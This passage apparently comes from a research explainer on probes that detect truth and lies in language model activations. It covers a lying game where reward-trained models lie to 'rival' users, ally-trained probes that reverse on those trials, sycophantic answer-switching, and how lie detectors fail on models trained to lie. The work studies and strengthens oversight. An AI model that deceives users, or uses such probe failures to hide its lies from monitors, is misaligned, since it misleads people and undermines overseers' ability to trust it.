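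Bürger and colleagues' classifier, TTPD, finds the truth direction G from both affirmative and negated statements, then a second direction that separates the two polarities. Logistic regression on the scores along both directions classifies each statement as true or false, which in effect lets the cutoff on G depend on polarity. On new topics, TTPD was 93.9% accurate, compared with 92.2% for a difference in means with one cutoff. With balanced data the two methods find nearly the same truth direction, so the polarity score probably accounts for most of the 1.7-point difference. It would add little to paired accuracy when both statements have the same polarity, because their polarity scores would mostly cancel.

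TTPD also reached 93.8% on 104 clear lies and truthful replies from role-play scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent is asked about a house with termites. But after Bürger and colleagues removed both G and P from the activations, another direction still separated true from false city statements. It failed on other topics, even when they trained it on both affirmative and negated city statements. Varying polarity therefore rules out only features whose link to truth reverses under negation, not those that track truth only on some topics.

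### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Dylan Jayabahu created a similar problem with lies in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In each trial, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

The prompt also assigns a letter to each value, for example L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with one letter. The letters change randomly between trials, so the letter the model is about to write does not reveal whether the bit is 0 or 1.

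The probe reads the activations just before the answer, and its score should be higher when the secret bit is 1. It decodes the bit's true value, whatever answer the model then outputs.

On ally trials, the secret bit always equals the prescribed answer, which is the answer the model should give. Labeling the trials by either one produces the same labels, so logistic regression gives the same w and b. More ally trials cannot show what this probe measures, even if it classifies them all correctly.

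On rival trials, the labels are opposites. If trials with a secret bit of 1 outscore those with a secret bit of 0 in 20% of comparisons, then trials with a prescribed answer of 1 outscore the others in 80%. With ties counted as half, this gives

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

The equation follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any score. A probe with an AUROC near zero for truth therefore ranks rival trials almost perfectly by the prescribed answer.

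Jayabahu notes a parallel with negation, in which ally trials correspond to affirmative statements and rival trials to negated ones. If τ is the secret bit (written as +1 or −1) and p is +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, the prescribed answer is τp. This equals τ on every ally trial, so a probe trained only on ally trials cannot separate the direction for the bit from the direction for the prescribed answer.

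The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, which Jayabahu trained with rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals. The model lied in every rival trial tested. The table shows the AUROC for truth on rival trials, using activations from the final layer. "Mixed" probes were trained on both kinds of trial, with the secret bit as the label.

| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Ally-trained probe | Mixed probe |
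|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded, mean of three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to lie | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, one answer for all rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, one answer for all rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The mixed probes show that the secret bit was still readable. Without them, the 0.006 could be mistaken for evidence that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it.

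The last two models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and the probes trained on their ally trials did not reverse. The labels on ally trials are the same for all six models, so whether a probe follows truth or the prescribed answer on rival trials depends on the model's activations.

Matched pairs would not have prevented the reversal. Pairing two rival prompts that differ only in the secret bit would cancel everything they share. But in the normal model, removing shared offsets moves paired accuracy further from 50% than the AUROC is, so an AUROC of 0.006 would become a paired accuracy of 0.6% or less.

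### Limits of the mixed probe's success

The mixed probes had about 700 training trials and the ally-trained probes about 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. More ally trials still could not have shown which label the probe was following, because the labels match each other on every ally trial.

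A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit. The mixed probe may be reading a copy the model has carried forward, which would require no judgement about truth. To test this, Jayabahu used prompts that made the model work out the bit. One prompt gave the number of items in two queues and defined the bit by which queue was longer. On a Gemma-2-9B model told to lie, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4.

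The delay suggests that the probe wasn't copying a word from the prompt. But this model lied in only some of the rival trials, and three attempts to use rewards to train a model to lie about an inferred bit failed. The most striking result, a near-zero AUROC on a model that always lies to rivals, was therefore found only for stated bits.

Mixed training also does not guarantee a direction that works on other tasks. Jayabahu trained mixed probes on stated bits in the reward-trained Gemma model, then tested them on inferred bits, another version of the same game, without retraining. The direction reversed again, with AUROC as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on the inferred bits reached 1.000.

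Even perfect ranking does not show that the model uses the information. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

A separate experiment shows that a probe can be perfectly accurate on ally trials and still rank rival trials mostly in reverse. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B one of several instructions to deceive rivals. For one instruction, he compared a probe trained on ally trials with that instruction to a probe trained with a different one. Both were 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

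### Which kinds of lie a probe misses

In the lying game, the true answer and the prescribed answer differ by design. Ying and colleagues tested whether such differences also make probes fail in more varied text. Their probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with a user.

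For the sycophancy pairs, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct first answers a science or mathematics question without any context, and this answer is treated as its belief. It then answers again, given a biography of an expert user who states a preferred answer. In the sycophantic example, the user prefers a different answer and the model switches to it. In the honest example, the user prefers the model's original answer and the model keeps it. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe that only detects agreement gives them the same score.

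Their pairs for the first four kinds of truth are less well controlled. Gemini 3 Pro generated true claims and then made them false, either by adding "not" or by changing a number or another detail. When it added "not", the affirmative statement was usually the true one, so a preference for affirmative statements would raise paired accuracy. The other changes limit this effect, since "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes" is as affirmative as the true version. Separate results for pairs with and without an added "not" would show how much the effect matters.

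A second test set, called expectation-inverted, begins with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie. Their honesty labels are therefore the opposite of the literal-truth labels, and the two AUROCs again add up to one.

On this set, a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked whether the model did as the user expected would have an AUROC of 1. The probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth. Its training labels marked false statements as honest, so it partly reversed the ranking there too.

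Joint training, described earlier, also repaired the failures on this set. But what a jointly trained probe measures depends on whether its labels count a true statement by someone told to lie as honest. To succeed on both ordinary statements and the expectation-inverted set, the probe has to score true statements higher than false ones in the ordinary set and lower in the inverted set. Since p = −1 for the inverted prompt, this requires h to be larger than g, so the probe must rely more on τp than on literal truth. Jayabahu's mixed probes were instead trained on labels for literal truth in every trial, which requires g to be larger.

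The difficulty persists in larger models. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the model to lie, the detectors did better on more capable models. But every detector that used activations or output probabilities showed the drop described earlier on models trained to lie.

### Building pairs that expose the wrong feature

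Matching cancels a feature's own effect on the score but not its interaction with truth. Two negated statements share the word "not", so k disappears from the difference between their scores, but h remains because "not" reverses what P contributes. A good test therefore keeps features such as polarity, topic and the user's role the same within each pair and varies them between pairs.

Some features can't be the same within a pair. For example, one statement will nearly always be more likely than the other, so the true statement should be the more likely one in half of the pairs. In general, no rival feature should help predict which statement is true.

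Each group of pairs needs its own result. Suppose a test varies whether the statement is negated, whether the prompt asks for honesty, and whether the user agrees with the statement. This gives eight groups, and with 100 pairs in each, the standard error per group is at most 5 percentage points. The lowest result matters more than the average, because a group at 100% and a group at 8% average an unremarkable 54%.

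The sign of w has to be fixed before testing, because choosing it separately for negated pairs would change the example probe's paired accuracy from 8% to 92%. A reversed group is still informative. A paired accuracy of 8% shows that the probe detects a feature strongly related to truth and that the relation has changed direction, whereas 50% may mean that the probe detects nothing relevant.

The training data needs the same balance, which is often harder to achieve there. Mixed training in the lying game required rival trials labelled with the secret bit. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no such examples.

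Some rival features can't be fully separated from truth even in a test. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "believed by most Westerners". Separating truth from common belief requires true statements that most people reject, and the labels on those statements are also the most open to dispute.
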